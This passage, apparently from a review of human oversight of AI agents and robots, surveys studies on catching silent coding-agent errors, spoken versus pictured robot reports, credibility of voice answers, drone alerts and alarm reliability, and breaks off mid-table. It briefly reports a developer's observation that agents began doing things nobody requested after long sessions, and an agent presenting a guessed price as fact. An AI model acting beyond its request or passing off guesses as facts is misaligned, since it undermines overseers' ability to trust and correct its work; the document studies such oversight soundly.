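In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent's code is wrong but passes the supplied checks. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the checks fail, and in two it contained a silent error that the checks did not catch. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

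One task was to add up a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

People fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got:

| How far the person got | Cases |
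|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different kind of error | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the error but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

Most people who missed the error had made some effort to check. The largest group did nothing likely to expose it. For instance, asking the agent to "check the code" produces activity and a reassuring reply, but doesn't require the person to think about what could be wrong. A smaller group had the evidence on the screen but misread it, much like someone who watches an agent take a risky action and considers it routine.

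These failures need different help. An interface that displays more evidence may help people in the first group, who never saw a wrong result. People in the second group need to know what the right result would have been. For the billing task, the interface could show that no test has included a refund, so that people know where to look, without labeling the code as wrong.

People rarely suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the silent error in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time probably went into repairs, so five more minutes of checking might not have been enough.

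People fixed more silent errors after they saw how their first three solutions had done, going from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to go beyond the supplied checks, but they chose better tests and read the results more accurately. Among those who produced evidence of an error, 11 of 15 recognized it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Practice may explain some of this, but people had also learned that the code could be wrong when everything looked fine. One participant said failing a task had made them suspect a trap.

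An obvious failure had a briefer effect, if any. People fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with failed checks, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That would fit the older findings on complacency. But those 11 cases come from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, with 8 percent of errors fixed in one and 75 percent in another.

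### What an interruption costs

In He and colleagues' experiment, people who both edited the agent's plan and checked its steps took longer, and the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the estimated thirty. They succeeded 56 percent of the time on average, compared with 54 percent for people who did neither, and reported a higher workload on the NASA-TLX. Editing plans mainly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while checking steps affected effort and people's ratings of their own performance.

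Stepping in has been more worthwhile with other systems. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research on three, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. Whether stepping in is worth the effort presumably depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and whether the person can spot them. Confirming every action takes the most effort, and approval fatigue makes it less effective as the prompts add up.

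Designers can reduce interruptions by sorting actions according to their consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents show high-impact actions to the person in advance or ask for approval, while a log and a later check may be enough for low-risk browsing. Payments, deletions and messages to other people are easy to sort. The aquarium price that an agent estimated in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study is much harder, because looking up a ticket price is low-risk browsing, yet the estimate spoiled the answer.

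Pista's rule of stopping at decisions that affect later steps would cover the estimate if the agent recognized it as a decision. An agent that treats its guess as a fact will not stop to ask about it. The person then has to notice the guess without being asked, which people did badly in these experiments.

Longer tasks make this harder. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study noticed that after half an hour or an hour, an agent began doing things nobody had requested. Dividing the work into small pieces makes each plan and result easier to check, but there are more of them to check. Some errors are inconsistencies between pieces, which a person can miss when reviewing each piece separately. Another developer described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, made a different one elsewhere without taking the first into account.

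## Hearing or reading what a robot or AI reports

People who oversee coding and web agents mostly read what the agent has done. Robots and many AI assistants can also speak, which helps someone who is looking at something else, but a listener can't reread a sentence.

In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, Frijns, Hirschmanner and colleagues (2024) compared speech and pictures using real robot errors. Researchers often script a robot's failures in advance, but these errors came from the robot's own object recognition, and nothing in its software flagged them. The robot was Pepper, a humanoid with a built-in tablet.

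### One round with the Pepper robot

The experiment took place in a science museum in Vienna and simulated a household robot learning where its owner keeps things so that it can tidy up later. Each participant received six objects: wood glue, a package of glue, tape, a measuring tape, soldering tin and a multimeter (a device for measuring voltage and current). The robot Pepper scanned a cupboard by moving its head up and down, then asked the participant to arrange the objects on the shelves. The participant placed them however they liked and said "fertig," German for "done." Pepper asked them to step aside and scanned again for about ten seconds to look for the objects.

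Pepper then reported what it had found. In the speech condition, it described each shelf from left to right in sentences such as "The wood glue is on the left of the top shelf." In the picture condition, the tablet showed a simple drawing with an icon and a name for each object. Pepper turned so that the left of the tablet matched the left of the cupboard. In the combined condition, participants got both.

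If the software had overlooked the wood glue, the spoken report would describe five objects and the picture would show five icons. Pepper asked whether the report was correct. If the participant said no, Pepper moved to the right, scanned again and gave a new report. If that was also wrong, Pepper said it could not resolve the error, and the round ended. The participant then completed the NASA-TLX and a questionnaire about the robot's mistakes. Each of the 31 participants did one round in each condition, in varying orders.

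### What people caught

The software made at least one error in 58 of its 122 scans. It missed an object 69 times, reported an object that was not there 7 times and gave the wrong location for an object 4 times. Participants caused some of these errors on purpose, increasingly hiding objects or letting them overlap to test the robot as they got used to it.

| Result of the round | Rounds |
|---|---|
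| No error, and the participant reported none | 41 |
| Recognition errors, and the participant identified them | 31 |
| No recognition error, but the participant reported another problem, such as Pepper mishearing them | 12 |
| The participant's judgment was wrong or incomplete | 9 |

Frijns and colleagues count all but the last nine rounds as correct, or 84 of 93 (90.3 percent). That overstates how reliably people found errors, because more than half of the rounds had no recognition error to find. In their descriptions, seven of the nine misjudgments involved a recognition error, so people fully identified the errors in 31 of about 38 rounds that had any, or roughly 82 percent.

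This is still much better than most people did when checking web agents. Participants in the Pepper study had arranged the objects themselves a minute earlier and could look at the cupboard, so they knew what a correct report would contain. Someone checking the ticket prices an agent reports usually does not know the correct prices beforehand.

Five of the nine misjudgments occurred with speech, two with the picture and two with the combination. Frijns and colleagues consider these too few to distinguish between the conditions, and a rough calculation supports them. If speech and pictures were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur by chance more than 40 percent of the time. With two misjudgments for the picture, the difference would have been statistically significant only if there had been about nine for speech. The study could therefore have detected only a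 very large difference, so it does not show that the three conditions work equally well.

People also sometimes noticed errors without correcting them. In 7 of the 31 rounds where they identified the errors, they had told Pepper that its report was correct and mentioned the problem only on the questionnaire, so a real household robot would then have put things in the wrong place.

### Workload and preferences

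| | Speech | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged rounds, out of 31 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Average workload (raw NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 14.4 | 12.7 | 10.8 |
| Average frustration (0 to 100) | 14.7 | 15.3 | 9.5 |
| Participants who preferred it | 1 | 7 | 23 |

The differences in total workload were not statistically significant. All three scores were so close to the bottom of the scale that a better interface could not have lowered them much. Frustration was significantly lower with both channels than with either alone, though only by five or six points out of 100.

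Most participants preferred the combination. The seven who preferred the picture alone had more programming experience on average, and may have preferred it because they were used to tablets and diagrams. Preferences might differ in another group, since three of the four people in a pilot study preferred speech, one of them because the screen was hard to see.

Frijns and colleagues recommend starting with both channels and letting people switch one off. The results on frustration and preferences support this advice, as do accessibility considerations, but the error counts are too small to add much support. The task was also easy and had no consequences, because Pepper could not move the objects. Frijns and colleagues suggest testing whether harder tasks produce larger differences.

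### How speech and pictures fail differently

In one spoken round, Pepper left out three objects. The participant told the researcher that objects were missing, but confirmed the report to Pepper because everything it said about the other objects was right.

This is a natural way to answer. If somebody says the glue is on the top shelf and asks whether that is correct, "yes" is truthful even if nobody has mentioned the tape. People may expect a picture of the cupboard to be complete, so a missing object looks like a mistake. A picture also shows a gap where the object should be, while a listener has to remember which of the six objects have been mentioned. Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot in Park and colleagues' experiment with written reasoning, and speech probably makes omissions even harder to notice. Pepper might have helped by first saying how many objects it had found.

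The main advantage of speech, in line with multiple resource theory, is that people can look at each object while they hear about it. But speech is slow and can't be looked back at, and some participants worried about mishearing or forgetting part of the report. A picture stays in view, and people can check it in any order, but it gets crowded as the number of objects grows. Frijns and colleagues decided against showing camera images or a diagram of the robot's stored data because they expected both to look cluttered on the tablet. Their simpler drawing could not show that one object was behind another.

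Participants liked the combination of speech and pictures partly because it gave them double confirmation. Hearing "measuring tape" while seeing its icon protects against mishearing the word, but not against the robot's own mistakes, because the speech and the picture come from the same stored data. If the software misses the tape, both leave it out. Two matching reports could therefore make people more confident without making them more accurate. People also have more to check, which one participant gave as a reason for preferring the picture alone.

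### Errors that sound right

In *Identifying Speech Input Errors Through Audio-Only Interaction* (2018), Hong and Findlater tested whether people notice when speech recognition software gets their words wrong. Participants who heard the recognized text read aloud but could not see it missed more than half of the errors, even though they knew what they had meant to say.

Many speech recognition errors sound like the intended words. *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* gives the example of "lost my sight" and "lost my site," which sound the same but are spelled differently. A listener could also easily mistake "sixteen euros" for "sixty" in an agent's spoken report. Pepper's six objects had mostly distinct names, which may be one reason people did much better with them.

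Slowing speech can help people detect errors, especially when only the parts likely to contain errors are slowed. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) slowed the audio only where the recognition software's confidence was low. People detected 12 percent more errors than when the whole recording was slowed. This works only if the software produces some measure of confidence that tends to be low where the errors are.

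### Do people believe what they hear?

People may also judge a statement less critically when they hear it. In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) ran two online experiments with about 400 people each. Participants received six answers to everyday questions, either as text from a search engine or as the same words spoken by a smart speaker. Half the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Participants rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7.

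| Average credibility | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, accurate answers | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| First experiment, answers with false information | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Second experiment, accurate answers | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Second experiment, answers with false information | 5.24 | 5.56 |

In the first experiment, false information lowered credibility by 0.63 points for readers but only 0.31 for listeners. The second experiment found a similar difference. Speech made false answers more credible but accurate ones little or no more so, whereas a general increase in trust should have raised both equally. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a higher criterion for objecting. The effect is small, though, and people can rate an answer as less credible without finding the error.

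Listeners also rated answers that named no source about as credible as those that named a reputable one. Readers rated unsourced answers as less credible in the first experiment but not in the second, so it is unclear whether reading makes people more careful about sources.

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, ran two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants received the same information as a static encyclopedia entry, as a chatbot's answer that appeared on the screen as if typed, or as speech from a voice assistant. Some passages contained factual errors or contradicted themselves. In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate passages from inaccurate ones when they heard the voice assistant than when they read the static text.

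In *Hearing or Reading*, Utz describes a passage with such a contradiction. It lists the most common symptoms of appendicitis and then says that about 80 percent of patients do not have the typical symptoms. A reader can go back and compare the two sentences, while a listener has to remember the earlier one. Utz also suggests that a humanlike voice makes people feel they are talking to an intelligent being, so they assume it is telling the truth, as they would in conversation.

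The typed answers in Anderl and colleagues' experiments help separate these explanations, because people could reread them but they still resembled a conversation. In the first experiment, people judged the typed answers about as well as the static text. In the second, they judged the typed answers less well than the static text and no better than the voice. Being unable to reread therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the two experiments differ on how much the conversational style matters.

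People tend to believe information that is easy to process, a quality psychologists call processing fluency. But Anderl and colleagues' participants found the voice harder to follow than either kind of text, and they reported about the same mental effort in all three conditions. The popular idea that speech is so easy to take in that people stop thinking critically therefore does not explain why they found the voice more credible.

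*Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation* (Shi and Xue, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people worked with an AI model on tasks that had rules to follow. Those who used voice produced worse results. Shi and Xue propose that talking is so easy that people skip the careful thinking typing would require, yet feel they have done it. The gap between how much people trusted the AI and how much trust it deserved also appeared larger with voice, but the pilot did not establish this. The study cannot separate the effect of hearing the answers from that of speaking the requests.

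Designers could give listeners a way to check what they have heard, such as a command that asks for the source. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary of Gaiser's doctoral thesis by the research institute IWM, raises this possibility but notes that such tools only help people who use them. The thesis found that smart speaker users rarely question the answers.

### The same AI answers as text and as audio

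Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, asked people to judge the overall quality of AI answers. They took 100 requests from real conversations with AI models, each with two competing answers, and used a synthetic voice to make audio versions. Ninety-four people each judged about 20 pairs, either all as text or all as audio. They rated each answer from 1 to 100, then picked the better one or called the pair a tie. Listeners had to play each answer in full once and could then replay it.

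Listeners took 136 seconds per pair and readers took 79, but the two groups rated the task about equally difficult.

Readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 requests, about the rate expected by chance. But people's tastes varied so much that members of the same group hardly agreed more. When Broukhim and colleagues randomly split each group in two on a subset of 30 requests, the halves agreed 54 percent of the time among readers and 56 percent among listeners. Half-groups give noisier averages, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 53 percent figure is still weak evidence that hearing an answer changes which one people prefer.

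Broukhim and colleagues have better evidence from a statistical model of the individual ratings. The model fitted significantly better when the effect of audio could differ between requests. Hearing the answers seems to have changed people's preferences on some requests, but in no consistent direction.

The three requests with the largest differences suggest why:

| Request | The two answers | Readers' average ratings | Listeners' average ratings |
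|---|---|---|---|
| A six-month story for professional wrestling | A plainer story; a richer one that crowns the champion after three months and breaks off | 73; 45 | 73; 90 |
| An interesting fact about fish | Three facts; one fact | 82; 48 | 58; 91 |
| Something lighter to watch | A recommendation; a recommendation followed by stray, made-up dialogue | 66; 68 | 75; 34 |

The request was for six months, a clear requirement that the richer wrestling story did not meet. Readers marked the story down heavily, but listeners rated it far above the other one. One listener noticed that something was wrong with the audio but still thought the story was much better. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that a story's structure is harder to check in 72 seconds of narration than on a page. An overseer checking that an agent completed every part of a task would face the same difficulty.

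The other two requests show that listeners can also be more critical than readers. Readers were happy to get three facts in response to the fish request, but one listener objected that it asked for only one. Stray dialogue barely bothered readers, who could skip it, but listeners had to sit through it and rated the answer far lower. Speech may therefore make it harder to notice that something is missing or out of place in the overall structure, but easier to notice something that interrupts the flow.

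These are the most extreme examples out of 100, and only about nine people in each group rated each answer. Broukhim and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis. Participants were also saying which answer they preferred, not looking for errors. A listener might know that the wrestling story was too short and still enjoy it more.

Results from one synthetic voice may not apply to another. When listeners chose a winner, their two ratings were 28 points apart on average, compared with 42 for readers. In a follow-up test, the most expressive voice appeared to close more than half of this gap between listeners and readers.

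### Speech against signal lights

Emergency room staff have to watch the patient and have little time to look at a screen. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments* (Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a robotic crash cart, which holds the drugs and equipment for resuscitation. At a medical training event, teams of nine or ten had 15 minutes to treat a mannequin representing a critically ill one-year-old boy, while actors playing relatives cried, shouted and interrupted.

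Some teams had a cart that told them where to find a supply, for example by saying "Drawer 1." Others had a cart with a light that blinked on the correct drawer, and the rest had an ordinary cart. A medical professional secretly operated the robot, so the experiment tested the signals, not the robot's intelligence.

People reported less effort with speech than with the lights (p = 0.021) or the ordinary cart (p = 0.019). They also reported lower mental demand with speech than with the lights (p = 0.042), but the overall difference in mental demand between the three carts was not quite significant (p = 0.054). Tanjim and colleagues conclude that speech reduced both effort and mental demand compared with both alternatives, but they report no significant difference in mental demand between speech and the ordinary cart.

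Even the result for effort is tentative. A test of all the workload scales together found no significant difference (p = 0.086). Workload ratings were available for only 45 of the 115 participants, and only 11 of those 45 had used the lights. Only four teams used each cart, so one unusually calm or chaotic session could have affected many of the ratings.

The result makes sense for such a short message. "Drawer 1" takes about a second to hear and lets people keep watching the patient, whereas they have to look at the cart to see a blinking light. One of the operators suggested moving the lights closer to the drawer handles, so the lights might have worked better with different placement. In a noisy room, longer spoken reports would compete with the team's conversation.

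Tanjim and colleagues observed that staff sometimes asked for supplies that were not in the cart, and the robot had no phrase for telling them so. When it stayed silent, staff could not tell whether the item was missing or the robot had failed to respond. The study did not measure whether people noticed errors.

### Longer and more complex reports

Few experiments, if any, have directly compared how many errors people catch in spoken and written AI reports as the reports get longer or more complex. Frijns and colleagues used six objects throughout, and the credibility experiments used short passages. The answers in Broukhim and colleagues' study varied in length, and longer ones received higher ratings, but the difference was smaller among listeners. This doesn't show that listeners found more errors in long answers.

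Pepper needed about 15 words for each object, so a spoken report on six objects was about 90 words long. At 158 words a minute, the speed of the main voice in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment, that takes 34 seconds. A report on 30 objects would take nearly three minutes, and a listener unsure whether it had included the soldering tin might have to hear it all again. Thirty icons would crowd a tablet, but a person could check them one shelf at a time and look at any icon again.

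A direct test would give people the same reports as speech, text and pictures, with 6, 12 or 24 items in each. Some reports would omit an item, some would misplace one, and some would be correct, so that researchers could measure false alarms as well as detection. As reports got longer, listeners' detection of omissions would probably fall behind readers' fastest, because each additional item gives listeners more to remember. Listeners might detect misplaced items almost as well as readers if they could look at each item as they heard its name.

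## Sound and touch alongside the screen in drone supervision

A tone or vibration carries much less information than a spoken sentence, but people can notice it immediately while looking at something else. Drone supervision is a good test of these signals because the overseer already has to watch maps, camera pictures and gauges.

### Noticing that the wind has changed

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal feedback enhances human belief updating performance and reduces cognitive load*, had 30 people supervise a simulated drone as it flew itself through part of Manhattan. Most were students in their twenties with little experience of drones or virtual reality. Participants wore a headset that showed a control desk with a map, the drone's view and wind information.

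Wind between tall buildings can push a drone off course. In the simulation the wind changed about every 20 seconds, and participants had to press a button as soon as they thought it had. They could also make the drone fly more cautiously or more aggressively. Each person did the task with four kinds of feedback, in random order:

| Feedback | How people learned about the wind | Average response time | Share of reports that were correct |
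|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Numbers for the wind speed in three directions | 3.23 s | 0.17 |
| Panel and arrows | The numbers, with graphics showing direction and strength | 2.61 s | 0.24 |
| Vest only | Vibrations on the side the wind came from, stronger in stronger wind | 1.67 s | 0.22 |
| Panel, arrows and vest | All of these together | 1.08 s | 0.43 |

Sun and colleagues call the task belief updating, meaning that overseers revise what they think is true about the wind when new evidence arrives. Participants only had to report that the wind had changed, not estimate its new speed or direction.

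Someone who believes an agent is working correctly also has to change their mind when the evidence turns against that belief. But people in the experiment had to detect changes in the wind, not mistakes by the drone. They could do this by comparing the current signal with the one a moment earlier, whereas someone checking a ticket price has to know or look up the correct price. The wind also changed about three times a minute, so the experiment does not show how well people notice rare events.

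The response time is the delay between a change and the first report of it, counting only reports made within four seconds. The last column shows how many of people's reports came within four seconds after a change:

share correct = reports within 4 seconds after a change ÷ all reports

Sun and colleagues calculated this share over short stretches of each flight and then averaged the results. Someone who made one correct report and missed the next ten changes would get a perfect score, so the share is not a detection rate. The researchers do not report what share of the changes people noticed.

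Somebody pressing the button at random would be right about a fifth of the time, since four of every 20 seconds count as correct. The scores for the panel, the arrows and the vest alone are all close to that. Random presses that counted as correct would also have an average delay of about two seconds, so the vest's 1.67 seconds is weak evidence of fast detection. Only the full combination was clearly better than guessing. But the scoring may have made people look worse than they were, because when a flight's log was incomplete, Sun and colleagues assumed the changes were evenly spaced, although the simulation varied the intervals.

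With the full combination, people responded 2.15 seconds faster than with the panel (p < 0.001) and 0.59 seconds faster than with the vest alone (p = 0.045). No other difference in response time was statistically significant. That includes the difference between the arrows and the vest (p = 0.388), although Sun and colleagues write that people were significantly slower with the arrows. They report no standardized effect sizes for these comparisons.

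People rated the full combination as less demanding than the panel on all six NASA-TLX scales. They also rated the vest alone as less mentally demanding than the panel. But a load index based on pupil size, eye movements and blinking was higher for the vest alone than for the panel (p = 0.019), the arrows (p = 0.020) or the full combination (p = 0.003).

Sun and colleagues suggest that vibrations have no obvious meaning, so people worked hard to interpret them without realizing it. Alternatively, their eyes may have wandered because the vest-only condition had no wind panel to look at, and the index counts unsteady gaze as load. The eye data also showed no significant difference between the full combination and the panel, so only the questionnaire provides evidence that the combination reduced workload compared with an ordinary display.

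Nobody used the vest and panel without the arrows, so the experiment can't show whether the arrows were necessary or whether any readable display would have worked as well with the vest. It also didn't test sound.

### Flying one drone or two

An earlier experiment presented some information by sound instead of on screen, to pilots who were much busier. In Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, 36 student pilots each flew one mission with a single simulated drone and another with two. They steered each drone to ten targets in turn and answered a question about what they saw at each one. On the way, they searched the camera image for camouflaged bunkers and watched four gauges for system failures.

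A third of the pilots got all their information from the screen. Another third heard their instructions, plus an alarm when a gauge went out of range. The rest had an autopilot but no sound.

| | Screen only | Sound | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone: failures detected | 85% | 92% | 93% |
| One drone: time to detect a failure | 7.2 s | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| One drone: bunkers found | 57% | 45% | 92% |
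| Two drones: failures detected | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Two drones: time to detect a failure | 10.9 s | 3.9 s | 11.2 s |
| Two drones: bunkers found | 40% | 28% | 79% |

Pilots with sound detected more failures than pilots with only the screen (p = 0.03), and detected them much faster. Adding a second drone significantly slowed detection for pilots who had to watch the gauges, but not for those who heard the alarm. With the second drone, the advantage of sound in detection rate also grew from 7 to 25 percentage points, although with only 12 pilots in each group that growth could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Pilots who heard spoken instructions asked for repeats 39 percent less often with one drone and 25 percent less often with two.

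Sound did not improve steering, the accuracy of pilots' reports or the search for bunkers. Pilots with sound found fewer bunkers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). They should have had more time to search because they no longer needed to check the gauges, but Wickens and colleagues suggest that those checks had been too brief for the time saved to matter.

Unlike sound, which only changed how pilots received information, the autopilot removed a whole task. It flew straight along the route where the bunkers lay, so more of them came into view. Pilots also spotted a larger share of the bunkers that came into view. When flying one drone, they spotted 92 percent with the autopilot and 76 percent without it. When flying two, they spotted 79 percent with it and 52 percent without it.

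Once pilots had noticed a failure, identifying the faulty system and entering the drone's position took them about as long with the alarm as without it. The alarm prompted them to look at the gauges but didn't identify the fault. Similarly, a chime could alert someone that a web agent has run into trouble, but they would still have to find the problem in the trace.

People absorbed in another task can also fail to respond to an audible alarm. In a previous experiment with one drone (Wickens and Dixon, 2002, *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*), alarms helped during ordinary flight but not while pilots were inspecting a target up close. Wickens and Dixon attributed this to cognitive tunneling, in which people concentrate so closely on one task that they neglect others.

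The problem largely disappeared in the 2003 experiment, which offered small cash prizes for the best performance. Wickens and colleagues inferred that pilots in the earlier experiment could have responded but chose to finish what they were doing. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to fly with or without prizes, and few failures occurred during inspections in either experiment.

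### When a second channel helps

Burke and colleagues found in a 2006 meta-analysis of 43 studies that adding sound or touch to a visual display improved performance and may have lowered workload. People mainly became faster, and the number of errors they made changed little. Donmez, Cummings and Graham describe these results in their study of auditory aids for people supervising several drones.

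Pooled experimental results show how much the benefit of adding touch to a visual display depends on the situation. The figures are Hedges' g values, where 0.8 counts as a large effect.

| Advantage of vision with touch over vision alone | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| All results | 0.38 |
| Reaction time | 0.63 |
| Performance scores | 0.62 |
| When workload was high | 0.84 |
| When people did several tasks | 0.77 |

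List Apart's *Multimodal perception when multitasking works*, a guide for designers, recommends adding touch when people are busy or have several tasks, but sound when they have one task and a normal workload. The advice about sound is surprising, because multiple resource theory predicts that sound should help most when several visual tasks compete. The 2003 drone results fit the theory, since the alarm helped pilots who had several tasks. The averages combine many kinds of signals and tasks, so a designer should give more weight to an experiment that closely resembles the job.

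Whether the new signal supplements the display or replaces it also matters. *A Meta-Analysis of Vibrotactile and Visual Information Displays for Improving Task Performance* (Prewett, Elliott and colleagues, 2012) combined 45 studies and found that adding vibration to a task or to existing visual cues improved performance. Sun and colleagues' vest-only condition removed the panel, so this finding is no reason to expect the vest to work well alone.

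Touch works best for simple messages, according to three meta-analyses of tasks that interrupt other tasks in *Supporting Interruption Management and Multimodal Interface Design* (Lu, Wickens and colleagues, 2013). A vibration on the left side can signal someone to look left, but it would be very hard to explain through vibration that an agent had used a student price instead of an adult one.

Sound and touch cues can have very large benefits when they only need to show people where to look. In *Improving target detection in visual search through the augmenting multi sensory cues* (2013), 60 people searched for targets across several screens with no cue, a sound, a touch or both. With both cues, they missed 86 percent fewer targets than with none and made over 77 percent fewer false detections. They also found targets more than 43 percent faster, and their workload was more than 30 percent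 lower.

The computer presumably has to know where a target is to cue it like this. An interface for overseeing agents could give equally good cues only for errors that another system had already found. The overseer would get no cue for the remaining errors, and might search less carefully because cues usually appeared.

Getting people's attention faster does not always improve their work. In *Interruption Management*, Hopp, Smith and colleagues had 61 people monitor aircraft and read gauges for 30 minutes. People who received touch cues responded to more of the interrupting tasks, and faster, but made about as many errors on them as people without the cues. In *Effectiveness of Bimodal Versus Unimodal Alerts for Distracted Drivers*, Lewis, Penaranda and colleagues found that 22 people in a driving simulator braked faster after alerts that used two senses than after alerts that used one.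 Speed is valuable there because braking is the right response to a collision warning, but an overseer who gets an alert about an agent usually has to work out what happened before deciding what to do.

### A sound takes attention from another task

An alert is useful because it interrupts, but the interruption can harm the task a person is already doing. Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt measured both effects in *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources*. Thirty-six students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered, a simplified version of steering a vehicle. About every ten seconds they received a phone number of 4, 7 or 10 digits to repeat aloud. They either heard the number or saw it on a display placed at various distances from the target.

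People started to respond after 0.62 seconds when they heard the number and 0.90 seconds when they saw it right beside the target. But their steering error while answering was 10 percent larger when they heard the number. They had to say the number aloud in both cases, so speaking cannot explain the difference.

The start of the sound seems to have drawn attention away from steering. Another possible explanation is that people keep listening to a spoken message because they cannot go back to it as they can with text, but then longer numbers should have caused more trouble, and they did not. A shorter message would not prevent an interruption caused by the start of the sound.

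Visual messages also hurt performance once people had to look away to read them. When the number appeared 15 degrees or more from the target, people did better on both tasks with sound. Performance worsened fastest once they had to turn their heads. From the shortest distance to the longest, steering error grew by 70 percent and the time to answer by 30 percent.

For an overseer steering a robot by hand, these results suggest that a short text beside the camera picture may disturb steering less than a spoken message, but that sound is better if the text has to go on another monitor. A brief interruption is less harmful for someone reading an agent's trace, since the text does not move while they look away.

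Pooled results from 29 studies of simulated vehicle control were similar. People did better on the interrupting task when it arrived by sound, but their control of the vehicle generally did not improve. A designer who measures only how fast people respond to an alert would miss harm to their other tasks.

People also sometimes fail to feel a change in a vibration pattern if it happens while they are pressing a button or turning a steering wheel. This is more likely with a vest that vibrates continuously, like the one in Sun and colleagues' experiment, than with a separate alert, because the wearer has to notice that the vibration has become stronger or moved. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that people might get used to continuous vibration or tire of it during longer work.

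### Alarms that are sometimes wrong

The 2003 alarms gave pilots almost ideal help, and the vest reliably followed the simulated wind, but real warning systems miss problems and raise false alarms. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined 20 studies to estimate how reliable an automated aid must be to help. They concluded that people do worse with an aid that is less than about 70 percent reliable than with no aid. Reliability mattered more when workload was high, probably because busy people depend more on the aid.

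In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley compared aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. The two more reliable aids made people better at telling signals from other items, but the 60 percent aid did not. This is broadly consistent with a reliability threshold of around 70 percent. But an aid that does not help is not necessarily worse than none, since people may be able to ignore it if they have time.

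A more basic objection is that one percentage cannot describe how good an alarm is when errors are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are wrong. An alarm detects 90 percent of the wrong actions and stays silent for 90 percent of the correct ones:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 wrong actions | 9 | 1 |
| 990 correct actions | 99 | 891 |

The alarm correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 actions, so its reliability is 90 percent, above the 70 percent threshold. But 99 of its 108 warnings are false. An overseer who investigates each one will find 11 false alarms for every real error, and may reasonably start to respond slowly or not at all.

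The problem also arises in air traffic control. The FAA, which regulates aviation in the United States, tried to determine how accurate software should be when it warns controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. It found that the same software could appear very accurate or very inaccurate depending on the method of analysis. A threshold of 70 percent is therefore hard to apply unless everyone counts false warnings, missed conflicts and cases where the software was right not to warn in the same way.

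Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold of evidence that triggers an alarm, but the system will then miss more errors. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, treated reliability and this threshold as separate questions in another drone simulation. The choice of threshold depends partly on whether people keep checking for themselves while the alarm is silent, since they may then catch what it misses. People who take silence to mean that all is well will make omission errors, as Skitka and colleagues' participants did.

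People can also make too little use of a good aid. McCarley (2020) gave people an aid that had a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and indicated its level of certainty. Such an aid would be right about 93 percent of the time if signals and non-signals were equally common and it had no bias toward either answer. People still combined its advice with their own judgment poorly, and less efficiently than pairs of people working together. An aid's benefit therefore depends on both its accuracy and how people use it, so a single reliability threshold is unlikely to apply to every task.

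Changing how the aid presents its advice may not solve this. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, compared advice given as raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, some of them arranged spatially. The aid improved detection in these experiments, but people used its advice inefficiently in every format.

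## Commanding by text, speech, gesture or gaze

An overseer who notices a mistake still has to tell the machine what to do about it. People usually type to software agents and steer robots with joysticks or touchscreens, but researchers have also tried speech, hand gestures, gaze, and signals from the brain and muscles. Most of their experiments measure how hard people find it to give commands, and very few measure whether the interface helps people notice more of the machine's mistakes.

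### Asking a robot for parts by looking at them

In *GEAR* (Shahid, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025), 30 people assembled mechanical parts with the help of a robot arm. Some parts lay within reach, but the robot had to fetch four others. In the touchscreen condition, participants tapped a picture of the part they wanted. In the gaze condition, they wore eye-tracking glasses and looked steadily at the part for about 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. The robot then announced which part it was bringing.

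Half the participants built two sets of gears. The other half built one set and also fastened screws, which the researchers considered the more complex job. Everyone used both interfaces.

| Average workload (NASA-TLX) | Touchscreen | Gaze | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two gear sets | 24.39 | 17.39 | 7.00 | 0.128 |
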